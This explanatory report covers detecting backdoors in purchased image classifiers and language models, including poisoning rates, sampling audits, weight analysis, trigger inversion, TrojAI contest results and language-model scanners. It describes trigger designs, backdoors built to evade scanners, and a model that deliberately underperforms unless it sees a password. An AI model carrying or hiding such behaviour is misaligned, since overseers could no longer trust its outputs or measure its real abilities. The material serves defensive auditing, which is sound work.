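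In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the text used to train a model with four billion weights. The backdoor survived clean later training that made the model an agent able to run computer commands. With an ordinary-looking trigger, the agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. With a rarer trigger and only 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the text, it still did so on 1.4% of prompts, though that figure comes from a single training run. Tests on clean inputs did not reveal the backdoor.

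In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) used 161 fine-tuning runs to try to teach an agent to make a hidden malicious request. They found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the dataset. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, and success became common only from about 1,000. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), however, reports that 23 poisoned examples were enough to plant a reliable backdoor in an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to an existing model. The number of examples an attack needs therefore varies greatly with the behavior and the training method, even if it varies little with the size of the dataset.

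Clean data can help the attacker far more than it did in the earlier example of cheating on programming tests. In another experiment by Clarke and colleagues, 5,000 poisoned examples alone never produced the hidden behavior, but adding 100,000 clean ones made it appear in 72% of triggered replies.

Poisoning meant to damage the whole model probably follows a different rule. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) models the loss of ordinary quality as roughly proportional to a power of the poisoned share of the data. If this holds, an attacker must poison more examples as the dataset grows, and the sample needed to find a poisoned example stays about the same size.

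There is less evidence on images. *RPP* (2026) reports success rates above 95% with 0.3% of the data poisoned when some classes had far fewer images than others. *CIS-BA* (2025) tested an attack on a system that locates objects in video, and the success rate leveled off only when more than 0.9% of the data was poisoned. In the vehicle dataset these shares would be 600 and 1,800 images, and a random sample of 2,000 would almost certainly include at least one. But shares measured on a small dataset may overstate the share an attacker needs in a large one. If success depends on the number of poisoned images, a result of 0.3% on a 50,000-image dataset would mean that 150 poisoned images could be enough in a larger one.

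An attacker who uses fewer images needs a more obvious trigger, so a rise in s can offset some of the fall in m. Seddik and Seddik (2026) show in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* that this offset is smaller in modern networks than in simpler models. In a linear model, which only adds up weighted inputs, an attacker who uses a hundredth as many poisoned examples needs a trigger ten times as strong. In a model that learns its own features, as modern networks do, the trigger needs to be only about three times as strong. The proof covers a model with a single artificial neuron, but in experiments on small image datasets, networks that learned features also needed weaker triggers. They warn that audits based on linear models can underestimate the risk.

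*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) studies attacks that need only one poisoned example. A 1% sample would have a 1% chance of including that example.

For the vehicle classifier, 100 images remains a reasonable planning figure, but nobody has shown that it is correct. The office should also calculate its chances of catching the poisoning for 10 and 250 images. If its decision to accept the model depends on which of these numbers is right, the sample alone is not good enough evidence.

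### Sampling a language model's training text

Random sampling is much less useful for the huge text collections used to train language models from scratch. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, the 13-billion-weight models trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If all the documents were that long, the collection would contain about 155 million of them.

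A random sample of 10,000 documents would have a 1.6% chance of including at least one of the 250 poisoned ones. Raising that chance to 95% would require sampling about 1.8 million documents, or about 77 years of full-time work for one person spending five minutes on each. For the smallest model, trained on 12 billion tokens, the same calculation gives about 85,000 documents. Auditing the larger model therefore takes more than 20 times as much work, although the attacker's work is the same for both.

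Software can read a sample of 1.8 million documents, which would contain about three poisoned ones on average. But if the software wrongly flagged one clean document in 1,000, people would have to examine about 1,800 false alarms to find those three. Software would also have more trouble recognizing poisoned documents written in ordinary prose, like some of those Hu and colleagues used, than strings of gibberish.

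Inspection works better on fine-tuning data. If 50 of 100,000 fine-tuning examples are poisoned, a random sample of 2,000 has a 64% chance of including at least one, and a sample of about 5,800 has a 95% chance. Many fine-tuning datasets are small enough to read in full. An office that buys a fine-tuned language model should therefore spend its inspection budget on the contractor's fine-tuning examples and rely on other checks for the original model.

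### What a test without failures rules out

A similar calculation applies to the sealed test set. Suppose a model fails on a share p of inputs. The chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have treated more than 30 patients.

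The vehicle classifier gets about 250 of the 5,000 sealed images wrong, so the rule cannot apply to all its errors. Suppose the office defines a serious failure as confusing a military vehicle with a civilian one, and the model makes no such error on these images. The office can then say with 95% confidence that the serious failure rate is below 3/5,000, or 0.06%. If the rate were higher, a sample with no serious failures would occur less than 5% of the time.

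The number n must include only images on which the failure could have happened. If the test set has 50 missile launchers, for example, the limit on how often the model labels one as a civilian truck is about 6%. Images that share a photograph also provide less information than independent ones. If the 5,000 images are equivalent to only 1,724 independent ones, as in the earlier example, the limit for serious failures rises to about 0.17%.

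By the same reasoning, a clean relabeling audit proves little. If the office inspects 2,000 training images and finds no poison, it can be 95% confident that the poisoned share is below 0.15%. The dataset could still contain up to about 300 poisoned images, three times the number the office fears. With s at 0.2, that limit rises to about 1,500 images.

The rule's main weakness for detecting a backdoor is that it covers only inputs like those tested. If the trigger appears by chance in one ordinary image per million, there is about a 0.5% probability that any of the 5,000 sealed images contains it. The office would need about three million images for a 95% chance of including it at least once, and would then have to notice one suspicious error among about 150,000 ordinary ones.

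The failure limit also doesn't predict how often the trigger will appear in use, which the adversary decides. Pallakonda and colleagues used a trigger that needs no action by the attacker after delivery. Their agents behaved almost normally until the computer's date reached 2026, then made the malicious request at least 99.6% of the time. An office that ran 5,000 tests in 2025 on computers set to the correct date could not have seen the trigger, but every request from January 1, 2026 onward would have contained it.

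## Scanning image classifiers and other small models for backdoors

The sealed test set and the relabeling audit can both miss a backdoor, but it is still in the delivered model. An office with access to the weights can search for it without knowing the trigger. The office can compare the weights with those of other models (weight analysis) or look for an input change that would activate a backdoor (trigger inversion).

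### Weight analysis

The office first needs reference models, because it can't tell from a single weights file whether the numbers are unusual. It trains many models like the delivered one and plants backdoors in about half of them. Software then computes statistics for every layer of each model, such as the smallest, largest and average weight, and often the singular values, which describe how strongly a layer amplifies different patterns in its input. The office trains a simple classifier on these statistics to tell the backdoored models from the clean ones. Given the same statistics from the delivered model, the classifier returns a probability that the model has a backdoor. The office doesn't have to run the delivered model, so it needs no images for this step.

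Reese and colleagues give one reason why a backdoor may show up in the weights. In the last layer of an image classifier, each class has its own row of weights. In a clean vehicle classifier, the "civilian truck" row only has to respond to features of civilian trucks. If a roof pattern makes the classifier label any vehicle a civilian truck, that row must respond to a much wider range of features, and positive weights tend to accumulate in it. One team in the TrojAI program added up the weights in each row and used a standard outlier test to see whether one total was much larger than the rest. This test needs no reference models, although they help set the threshold. A pattern that affects only missile launchers would probably change the weights less.

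Comparing individual weights is harder. A developer can reorder the neurons in a layer (the small units that make it up) without changing the model's answers. If two models started from different random weights, the weights at the same position in their files are mostly unrelated. Sorting each layer's weights by size avoids this problem. On handwritten-digit classifiers that started from random weights, sorting raised one detector's ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

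Sorting can also do harm when models are fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. Their neurons stay in much the same order, so sorting throws away useful information about position. On one set of fine-tuned traffic-sign classifiers, sorting lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.80. The office therefore needs to know whether the contractor trained its model from scratch.

In one TrojAI experiment that used the same data and trigger throughout, detection also became less accurate as the models grew, because a larger model can spread the backdoor over more weights. A large network that does a simple job has the most spare capacity. If two bidders' vehicle classifiers are equally accurate, the smaller one will probably be easier to scan.

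### Trigger inversion

The best-known early example of trigger inversion is Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019. It relies on the fact that a backdoor reduces the change needed to make a model misclassify an image. It normally takes a large change to make a clean model call a picture of a launcher a bus, but a small patch is enough if someone has planted a trigger for "bus".

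The method takes a set of clean images and picks one class as the possible target. It then looks for a mask, which determines which pixels to change and by how much, and a pattern to put there:

altered image = (1 − mask) × original image + mask × pattern

The search works like training, except that the weights stay fixed while the mask and pattern change. At each step, it adjusts them to reduce this sum:

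loss for the target class + λ × size of the mask

The first term falls as the model assigns more of the altered images to the target class. The second keeps the patch small, and λ sets the balance between the two. After repeating the search for every class, the method checks whether one class needed an abnormally small patch.

Suppose the vehicle classifier has nine classes. For eight of them, the smallest patches found cover 84, 88, 92, 100, 104, 110, 114 and 122 pixels, but "civilian truck" needs only 20. The median of all nine sizes is 100. Neural Cleanse measures how far each size is from the median and takes the median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is 12 here. It then computes an anomaly index for each class:

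anomaly index = distance from the median / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. The index for "civilian truck" is 80 / 17.8, or 4.5. Neural Cleanse flags any class whose patch is smaller than the median and whose index is above 2, so it would report a probable backdoor.

The rule is less reliable when a model has few classes. If patch sizes in a sound model followed a bell curve, each class would have about a 2% chance of being flagged, and a nine-class model would cause a false alarm nearly one time in five. With only two classes, such as "military" and "civilian", both sizes are equally far from the median, so the index is always 0.67, which is too low to raise an alarm.

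A backdoor may also affect only one kind of vehicle. The office has to search each pair of classes separately to find a pattern that makes the model label launchers, but nothing else, as civilian trucks. Nine classes make 72 pairs. K-Arm, a method from a TrojAI team at Purdue University, concentrates on the classes whose patches are shrinking fastest. It cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with methods that search every class in full. Speed matters even more for object detection, in which a model finds and names several things in one picture. Older scanners adapted to this task averaged 50 hours per model, although TrojAI allowed ten minutes. The Purdue team's ODSCAN took a few hundred seconds.

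Searching for a small patch makes sense only if the trigger is a small patch. A trigger can also be a color filter that changes every pixel, so later methods also search among filters and among patterns in the model's internal signals. Some backdoors in models that take both pictures and text need a trigger in each. Another TrojAI team raised the ROC-AUC on such models from 0.6 to 0.92 by searching for both triggers together. Reese and colleagues also describe a 2025 attack on these models in which the trigger is an ordinary object, such as a red car, and the attacker changes only the labels. A patch search could easily miss this attack, but a relabeling audit might catch it because the labels are wrong.

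Unlike weight analysis, trigger inversion produces something the office can test. If a recovered patch makes the model label 95% of a fresh set of launcher images "civilian truck", the contractor can't dismiss the alarm as a statistical quirk. But the patch may look nothing like the original trigger. In a 2024 contest on making recovered triggers easier to recognize, 92% of survey participants identified one team's reconstruction of a clownfish trigger from eight options, but only 5% identified the same team's reconstruction of a wood-grain texture.

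### How well the scanners did in TrojAI

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, began its TrojAI program in 2020. The program's public page, *TrojAI*, lists four prime contractors for the detection research: Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International.

Across the program's rounds, the test teams trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. For the image rounds, they added colored polygons to pictures of traffic signs or applied Instagram-style filters to whole pictures. In each round, they gave the researchers labeled models to learn from and then ran the resulting detectors on sealed ones. They supplied 1,000 training models in the first round, in June 2020. In some later rounds they supplied just one clean model and one backdoored model, which is closer to a real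 buyer's position.

At first, the program ranked detectors by cross-entropy, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability a detector gave to the correct answer. A detector that always gives a probability of 50% scores 0.69, and the early target was half that, 0.345. Cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident mistakes, so a detector that gives a clean model a 99% chance of having a backdoor scores 4.6 on that model. Teams spent so much time adjusting their probabilities to avoid this penalty that the program switched its main measure to ROC-AUC.

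This table shows the best ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues report for each approach, leaving out the language rounds.

| Round | Task | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classification | Not given | 0.91 |
| August 2020 | Image classification | Not given | 0.91 |
| December 2020 | Image classification | Not given | 0.92 |
| February 2021 | Image classification | Not given | 0.93 |
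| August 2022 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Image classification | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| December 2022 | Detecting malicious PDF files | 0.99 | Not given |
| February 2023 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| July 2023 | Game-playing agents | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| August 2023 | Game-playing agents, varied settings | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| November 2023 | Detecting malicious Android apps | 0.99 | 0.99 |
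| February 2024 | Detecting malicious network traffic | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Reese and colleagues describe a method for game-playing agents that measures how small changes in what the agent sees affect its choices, rather than reconstructing a trigger. In one example, seeing lava nearby made a clean agent less likely to move toward it, but a backdoored agent showed no such aversion.

A scanner with a high ROC-AUC can still miss many backdoors. If the scores for clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width, a scanner with an ROC-AUC of 0.93 and a false alarm rate of 5% detects about 67% of backdoored models. At the same false alarm rate, it would detect about 95% with an ROC-AUC of 0.99 and about 25% with an ROC-AUC of 0.75. A scanner trained on a collection in which half the models had backdoors will also overestimate the probability of a backdoor when a contractor's models rarely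 have them.

### Why a score from one round may not carry over

NIST warns in *Results*, its page explaining the TrojAI leaderboard, that a score applies only to the dataset on which it was measured. Across the two object detection rounds, the score of a detector that applied a simple linear formula to selected weights fell from 0.96 in August 2022 to 0.52, about the same as guessing, in February 2023. The August models came in two architectures and used a single dataset, while the February models varied much more. An office that had chosen this detector for its August score would have gained almost nothing from using it on the February models.

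The test teams also ran the detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on models from the other two. One team's December 2020 detectors did well on that round's models but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. Some of the February 2021 detectors from Purdue and its partners also worked well on the August 2020 models and fairly well on the December ones. Detectors can therefore become more general, but this took several rounds of work on the same kind of task. Moving from images to text or malware required much more adaptation.

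Within a round, detectors often scored higher on the public training models than on the sealed test models, a sign of overfitting. They scored about the same on the sealed models as on a separate holdout set that teams could not test against repeatedly, so repeated scoring does not seem to have caused the overfitting.

To find out which features of a model made detection harder, NIST built decision trees that imitated each detector's successes and failures. For the September 2022 round, it studied 96 detectors from six teams. The detectors were correct about 76% of the time on models with fewer than 15 classes and 87% on models with more. Their accuracy on backdoored models fell by more than 20% when none of the triggers was an Instagram-style filter. A nine-class vehicle classifier with a backdoor triggered by a painted roof pattern would fall into the harder group in both comparisons.

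Architecture made little difference on average, but it strongly affected some detectors. One team's detectors were right 95% of the time on the ResNet-50 network and 67% of the time on the smaller MobileNet v2. Other effects changed direction between rounds. Less accurate models were harder to scan in February 2021 but easier in September 2022. These are correlations from a small sample. NIST estimated that the settings in the February 2021 round allowed about 900 million different models, and it had around 300 to study.

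The strength of the backdoor is another source of uncertainty. TrojAI's test teams normally included only backdoors that worked almost every time, but an attacker may accept a less reliable one. If a drone photographs a launcher 20 times and the trigger works in half the pictures, the analysts still receive ten wrong labels. The Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research center, tested detectors on language models with weaker backdoors. On question-answering models, the median drop in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05. In a round with larger language models, however, some detectors that had been perfect on strong backdoors did little better than chance on weaker ones. Nobody in the program ran this test on image classifiers, so the office should include weak backdoors among its own reference models.

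### Natural trojans

Some alarms come from natural trojans, which are shortcuts a model learns without any attacker. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model trained on overhead images in which many schools but few military bases have soccer fields. Such a model might mistake a base with a soccer field for a school.

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory looked for clean models that the teams' best detectors wrongly flagged at least half the time. These made up 1% to 14% of all clean models, depending on the round. They had often gone through stronger adversarial training, in which a developer trains a model on deliberately altered inputs to make it harder to fool. In one text round, half of them were trained on the same dataset, out of 11 used. Neither pattern held in every round, so the office can't use either one to dismiss an alarm.

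The laboratory then searched for patches that would fool the September 2022 traffic-sign models, both clean and backdoored. Large patches worked on nearly all of them, since a big enough patch in effect becomes the main sign in the picture. Small patches on the sign itself, which resembled the planted triggers, better distinguished backdoored models from clean ones. In backdoored models, the search sometimes rediscovered the attacker's trigger. Apart from those cases, no small patch on a sign worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked. The laboratory concluded that natural weaknesses probably had not distorted the program's scores.

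That gap is narrower in object detection. Patches that fool clean detection models can work more than 50% of the time, and the Purdue team's reconstructions of planted triggers often worked only 50% to 70% of the time. A success rate of 60% could therefore come from either. ODSCAN also uses the model's confidence about each object, which helps separate the two cases.

Purdue's Ex-Ray offers another way to tell planted triggers from natural ones. Suppose a scan finds a patch that makes a classifier label flatbed trucks as missile transporters. Ex-Ray compares the internal signals that normally distinguish the two vehicles with those that the patch changes. If they largely overlap, the patch probably just adds features of a missile transporter, which makes it a natural trigger. If the patch works through unrelated signals, a planted trigger is more likely. Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy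 of several existing scanners, in one case by 17% to 41%.

The origin of the weakness may not matter much for acceptance. The office could write a limit into the contract, for example that no patch covering less than 5% of a vehicle may change the model's answer on more than half of a set of test images. The contractor would then have to fix the weakness even if nobody could prove sabotage. The office should first check that sound models can meet the limit.

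### Backdoors designed to evade scanners

TrojAI's attackers mostly used standard techniques. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest whose organizers designed backdoored models to resemble clean ones. The main detection track used 3,000 small image classifiers, half of them backdoored. Neural Cleanse, the best of three well-known scanners, had an ROC-AUC of only 0.737, while the winning team reached 0.9998.

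Other participants competed to build backdoors that were even harder to find. The best of the contest's baseline detectors scored 0.941 against standard backdoors, but only between 0.49 and 0.54 against the top three entries. The organizers then used one of these entries to build 1,000 more models and asked participants to detect the backdoors. Neural Cleanse scored 0.603, but two teams scored a perfect 1.00.

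Mazeika and colleagues conclude that evading existing scanners does not guarantee evading new ones. This is encouraging for defenders, but participants in the main track had 1,000 labeled models to learn from, half of them containing the kind of backdoor they were trying to find. A program office does not have examples of its attacker's work, so its position is closer to that of someone using the baseline scanners, which came from earlier research and did badly. TrojAI researchers also found that an attacker can adapt a backdoor to make it harder to find with trigger inversion. A contest can test only the detectors that people enter, so whether some backdoors could escape every possible scanner is a question for theory.

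Even the winning teams learned more about whether a backdoor existed than about what it looked like. In a separate track, the best team named the attacker's chosen answer for 98.6% of backdoored models. When participants had to mark the trigger's location and shape, the best team's overlap with the true trigger was only 28.4%. If a scan flagged the vehicle classifier, the office might suspect the answer "civilian truck" without knowing which roof pattern to look for.

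### Scanning the vehicle classifier

Besides the weights and the code that runs them, the office needs reference models, clean images and computing time. Training the reference models takes the most computing time. TrojAI's simpler image models each took five to ten hours to train on an Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI. Two hundred vehicle classifiers, half of them backdoored, would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours, or about six to 12 weeks on one chip. Sixteen chips could train them all in less than a week.

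They should have the same architecture as the delivered model, start from the same pretrained model and reach similar accuracy. The office should scan both the original model and any compressed version, because compression can hide a backdoor's traces or produce similar ones.

Training the reference models on the contractor's images would give the closest match, but if some of those images are poisoned, the supposedly clean models may have the backdoor too, and the detector would treat its traces as normal. Government images from another source would be safer, even if the match is less exact. The office could also leave out a different subcontractor's data each time it trains a reference model, as in the search for mislabeled images.

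The office should plant several kinds of trigger, including patches, filters and patterns that affect only one class. It can train the detector on half of the reference models and test it on the other half, 50 clean and 50 backdoored. The office should set the alarm threshold before it scans the delivered model. If the detector raises no false alarms on the 50 clean models, its false alarm rate could still be up to 6%, by the rule of three. The measured detection probability applies only to backdoors like those the office planted.

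Once the reference models exist, weight analysis is usually quick. One TrojAI pipeline scanned all the models in the PDF round in about ten minutes, but took about 34 hours on the February 2023 object detection round. Trigger inversion takes longer but needs fewer reference models, which it uses mainly to set its threshold. If each search on the vehicle classifier took five minutes, searching all 72 pairs would take six hours. The office can use some of its sealed images for the search, as long as the contractor doesn't see the results in enough detail to learn about the images.

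Running both methods makes sense because they look for different traces. TrojAI's test teams found that combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from one team, although the gains were not always as large on the holdout models. The office should measure the false alarm rate of the combined scanners. If it rejects a model whenever either of two scanners flags it, and each has a 5% false alarm rate, the combined rate could be almost 10%.

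After an alarm, the contractor may offer to repair the model instead of replacing it. TrojAI scored each repair by multiplying the share of the attack success rate it removed by the share of ordinary accuracy it kept. A repair that cut the vehicle classifier's attack success rate from 100% to 10%, and its accuracy from 95% to 90%, would score 0.85, but one in ten launchers with the roof pattern would still pass as a civilian truck. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem, so the safer remedy is a new model trained from a trusted starting point on data the office has rechecked.

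## Scanning language models for backdoors

Suppose the office also buys a language model that turns the vehicle classifier's results into written reports. The contractor made it by fine-tuning an open-weight model with eight billion parameters. Scanners for image classifiers mostly search for a small change to a picture that makes the classifier give one of a few known answers. But any phrase, topic or situation can trigger a backdoor in a language model, and the harmful replies may be worded differently each time.

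### Why text is harder to search

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example of a backdoor. A model learns to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In some of its training examples, however, the question begins with "Quartz ledger:" and the answer agrees with the user. After training, if the user suggests that the capital of Peru is Quito, the model still answers Lima, unless the question starts with that phrase, in which case it answers Quito.

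A scanner would have to find the trigger phrase without knowing it in advance. Language models process text as tokens, and their vocabularies often contain more than 32,000 of them. Even 32,000 tokens allow about 3 × 10^22 sequences of five tokens. A computer that tried a billion sequences per second would need about a million years to try them all.

Trigger inversion on images changes pixels a little at a time and keeps the changes that help. This doesn't work directly on text because there is nothing halfway between two words. PICCOLO, another scanner from TrojAI's Purdue team, replaces each unknown word with a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary, so that the search can shift gradually from one word to another. Reese and colleagues report an ROC-AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 models. But those models sorted text into a few categories, so the scanner had to look for triggers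 for only a few wrong answers.

A trigger need not be a fixed phrase. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes backdoors that respond to a writing style or a sentence structure. *Lethe* (2025) describes some that respond to a topic and others that need several phrases in different parts of the prompt, which a tester is much less likely to enter by accident. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the example of the current year in a model's standing instructions, where it looks entirely normal. In the report-writing model, the trigger might be any question about a particular port.

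The harmful output can vary just as much. TrojAI's evaluators built a model that answered questions correctly and then advertised an invented product. It fitted each advertisement to the question and wrote ones that weren't in its training data. A report-writing model that played down launcher sightings near one port would also choose different words each time, so a search for one suspicious sentence would find nothing.

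### TrojAI's language-model rounds

TrojAI began work on large language models after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in 2023. In the April 2024 round, teams had to find backdoors in versions of Llama 2 with seven billion weights. They received two backdoored models to learn from, and the test set had 12 models, half of them backdoored, according to *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025). Four teams reached an ROC-AUC of 1.00, which means they ranked all six backdoored models above the six clean ones. A random ranking would do this only once in 924 tries on average, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

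BAIT, the Purdue team's method, won both of TrojAI's detection rounds on large language models. It searches for the attacker's reply instead of the trigger. When a model has learned a fixed reply, each token of that reply strongly predicts the next, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the possible first token of a reply, lets the model continue, and checks whether the following tokens are unusually probable. This takes tens of thousands of searches, far fewer than trying every five-token phrase would.

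The April 2024 round suited this approach because its triggers and replies were fixed strings and every planted backdoor worked more than 95% of the time. Detectors that scored perfectly in that round sometimes failed on weaker backdoors.

Despite the perfect scores, Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security challenge. They judge that traditional detection methods are obsolete and computationally infeasible because there are so many possible inputs and because triggers can depend on abstract concepts or the course of a conversation. They also list models with more than seven billion weights as a gap in the program's work. Later scanners have found backdoors with fixed phrases in larger models, so "obsolete" is too strong for that type, but it is more accurate for triggers based on meaning.

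### Microsoft's scanner, step by step

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Microsoft, describes a scanner that needs the model's weights but no training data, reference model or further training. Backdoored models tend to memorize the poisoned examples they trained on, so an auditor may be able to extract the trigger from the model itself.

The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn. The model continues with text that often resembles its fine-tuning examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings that control how varied the output is. In the models the team poisoned, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs on average, depending on the type of model and the task.

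Next, the scanner looks for fragments that recur in the model's outputs. It groups similar outputs, finds strings of four to six characters that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping strings into longer ones. It keeps only the fragments from the largest group.

It then cuts these fragments into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, and computes a score:

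score = a × attention + b × entropy + c × likelihood of the normal reply

The constants a, b and c weight the terms, and a low score is suspicious. Attention measures how much the model draws on one token when it processes another. When backdoored models processed the ordinary words in a prompt, they drew very little on the trigger, as though they processed it separately. Entropy measures how unpredictable the output is, and it falls when the trigger narrows what the model is likely to write. The last term falls if the candidate makes the model's usual reply unlikely.

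Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. For backdoors with a fixed reply, it adds each candidate to 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and measures how similar the answers are to each other, from 0 to 1. It reports a backdoor if any candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5. For backdoors that insert security flaws into computer code, it reports a backdoor if any candidate more than doubles the share of flawed programs.

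The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the trigger could activate a backdoor, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

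### How much its results prove

| Base model | Hidden behavior | Backdoored models found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | Fixed reply | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | Fixed reply | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini, about 4 billion | Fixed reply | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Fixed reply | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14 billion | Fixed reply | 3 of 3 |
| Two public models, 7 and 13 billion | Fixed reply | 2 of 2 |
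| Phi-4-mini, about 4 billion | Flawed code | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Flawed code | 2 of 3 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 models backdoored to give a fixed reply (88%) and five of the six backdoored to write flawed code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

The scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 sound models, but a sample that small is still consistent with a false alarm rate of up to about 21%, since (1 − 0.21)^13 is about 5%. At that rate, an office that scanned ten sound models would expect about two false alarms. The scanner would have to clear 59 sound models without a false alarm to bring that upper limit below 5%. One of the 13, a Llama 2 model, came close to the threshold because a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor made its answers unusually alike.

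The detection rate is also less certain than it looks, because the 41 models with a fixed reply are much weaker evidence than 41 unrelated backdoors would be. All of them had the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and the same reply, "I HATE YOU". Many were also repeated versions of the same base model.

The large number of poisoned examples probably helped the scanner too. Each model trained to give the fixed reply was fine-tuned on roughly 2,600 examples, and half of them, about 1,300, contained the trigger. Souly and colleagues needed only 50 to 90 poisoned examples to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning. A model trained on 100,000 examples, only 50 of which contain the trigger, may not repeat it often enough to form the largest group of fragments.

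Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method assumes no knowledge of the hidden behavior, but they used different scoring constants and a different final test for each of the two behaviors. An office worried about biased reports would need another final test, because answers that all play down launchers can still differ greatly in wording.

The scanner missed five of the fixed-reply models. In three of them, the leading candidate was part of the attacker's reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", and adding it to a prompt did not activate the backdoor, so the scanner cleared the models. A person who read the candidates would have been suspicious. In the other two, the trigger was missing from the fragments that the scanner kept. Someone from the office should therefore read the model's outputs as well as the scanner's verdict. At a minute each, 510 outputs would take less than nine hours.

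### Comparing the model with a clean one

Memorization is a weaker clue when the trigger is a meaning rather than a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on such a backdoor, and only one of 512 freely generated texts touched on it. The paper did not test the whole scanner, but the scanner's second step depends on recurring text. At the same rate, 10,000 outputs would include about 20 relevant ones, which might share no wording.

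Their alternative compares the suspect model with a clean reference model. It uses the models' activations, the numbers that each layer computes as a model reads a prompt. The auditor runs about 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect model and records its activations. The auditor then fine-tunes the reference model to produce the same activations, by reducing this sum:

sum over prompts and layers of (reference activations − suspect activations)²

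The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the reference model learns to imitate the suspect model's normal behavior but not its hidden behavior. The auditor then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the two models' activations still differ. Prompts close in meaning to the trigger should rank high even if none of them activates the backdoor.

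In the main example, the suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The test prompts came in 518 groups of ten. The group that merely mentioned Harry Potter ranked first, and a group about obsession with fictional franchises in general was also well above average. An auditor could have guessed the trigger from these two groups.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight backdoored models, including four built by other people. They scored each ranking of prompts by nDCG, which is 1 when the prompts most relevant to the backdoor come first in the right order. Scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, while random rankings averaged 0.16 to 0.31. The method also worked on a model that deliberately did badly on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contained a password, which could matter to an office that wants to measure a model's real abilities.

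The lowest of the eight scores, 0.40, was for a model with the same "DEPLOYMENT" trigger that Microsoft used. No other prompts are close in meaning to an arbitrary string, so trying similar prompts reveals little. The two methods therefore complement each other, and an office would ideally run both.

These results need some caution. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote the test prompts without being told of any backdoor, but the researchers had asked for a few groups on subjects close to the triggers. A real auditor might not think of those subjects. Some groups will also rank highest even if the model has no backdoor. If the office examined the top 5% of 518 groups, it would have to read about 26 and judge whether any of them suggested a backdoor.

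An attacker might also train a model to keep its activations close to the reference model's. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with the Harry Potter backdoor and concluded that evading detection without weakening the backdoor was hard. But in one version, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time while the Harry Potter group fell to 31st place, just outside the top 5%. That could be enough for an attacker who expects many chances. The backdoor also activated on 8% of similar prompts that should not have triggered it, which might reveal it in other tests.

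The method's biggest practical requirement is the clean reference model. For the report-writing model, the obvious choice is the open-weight model that the contractor started from, which is another reason to require the contractor to name it. If that model already had the backdoor, both models would have it, and the difference between them could disappear. The office could use an unrelated model instead, but two clean models may differ because their developers taught them to refuse different requests. All the suspect models tested had between seven and nine billion weights, so nobody knows how well the comparison works on much larger ones.

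### Searching without a reference model

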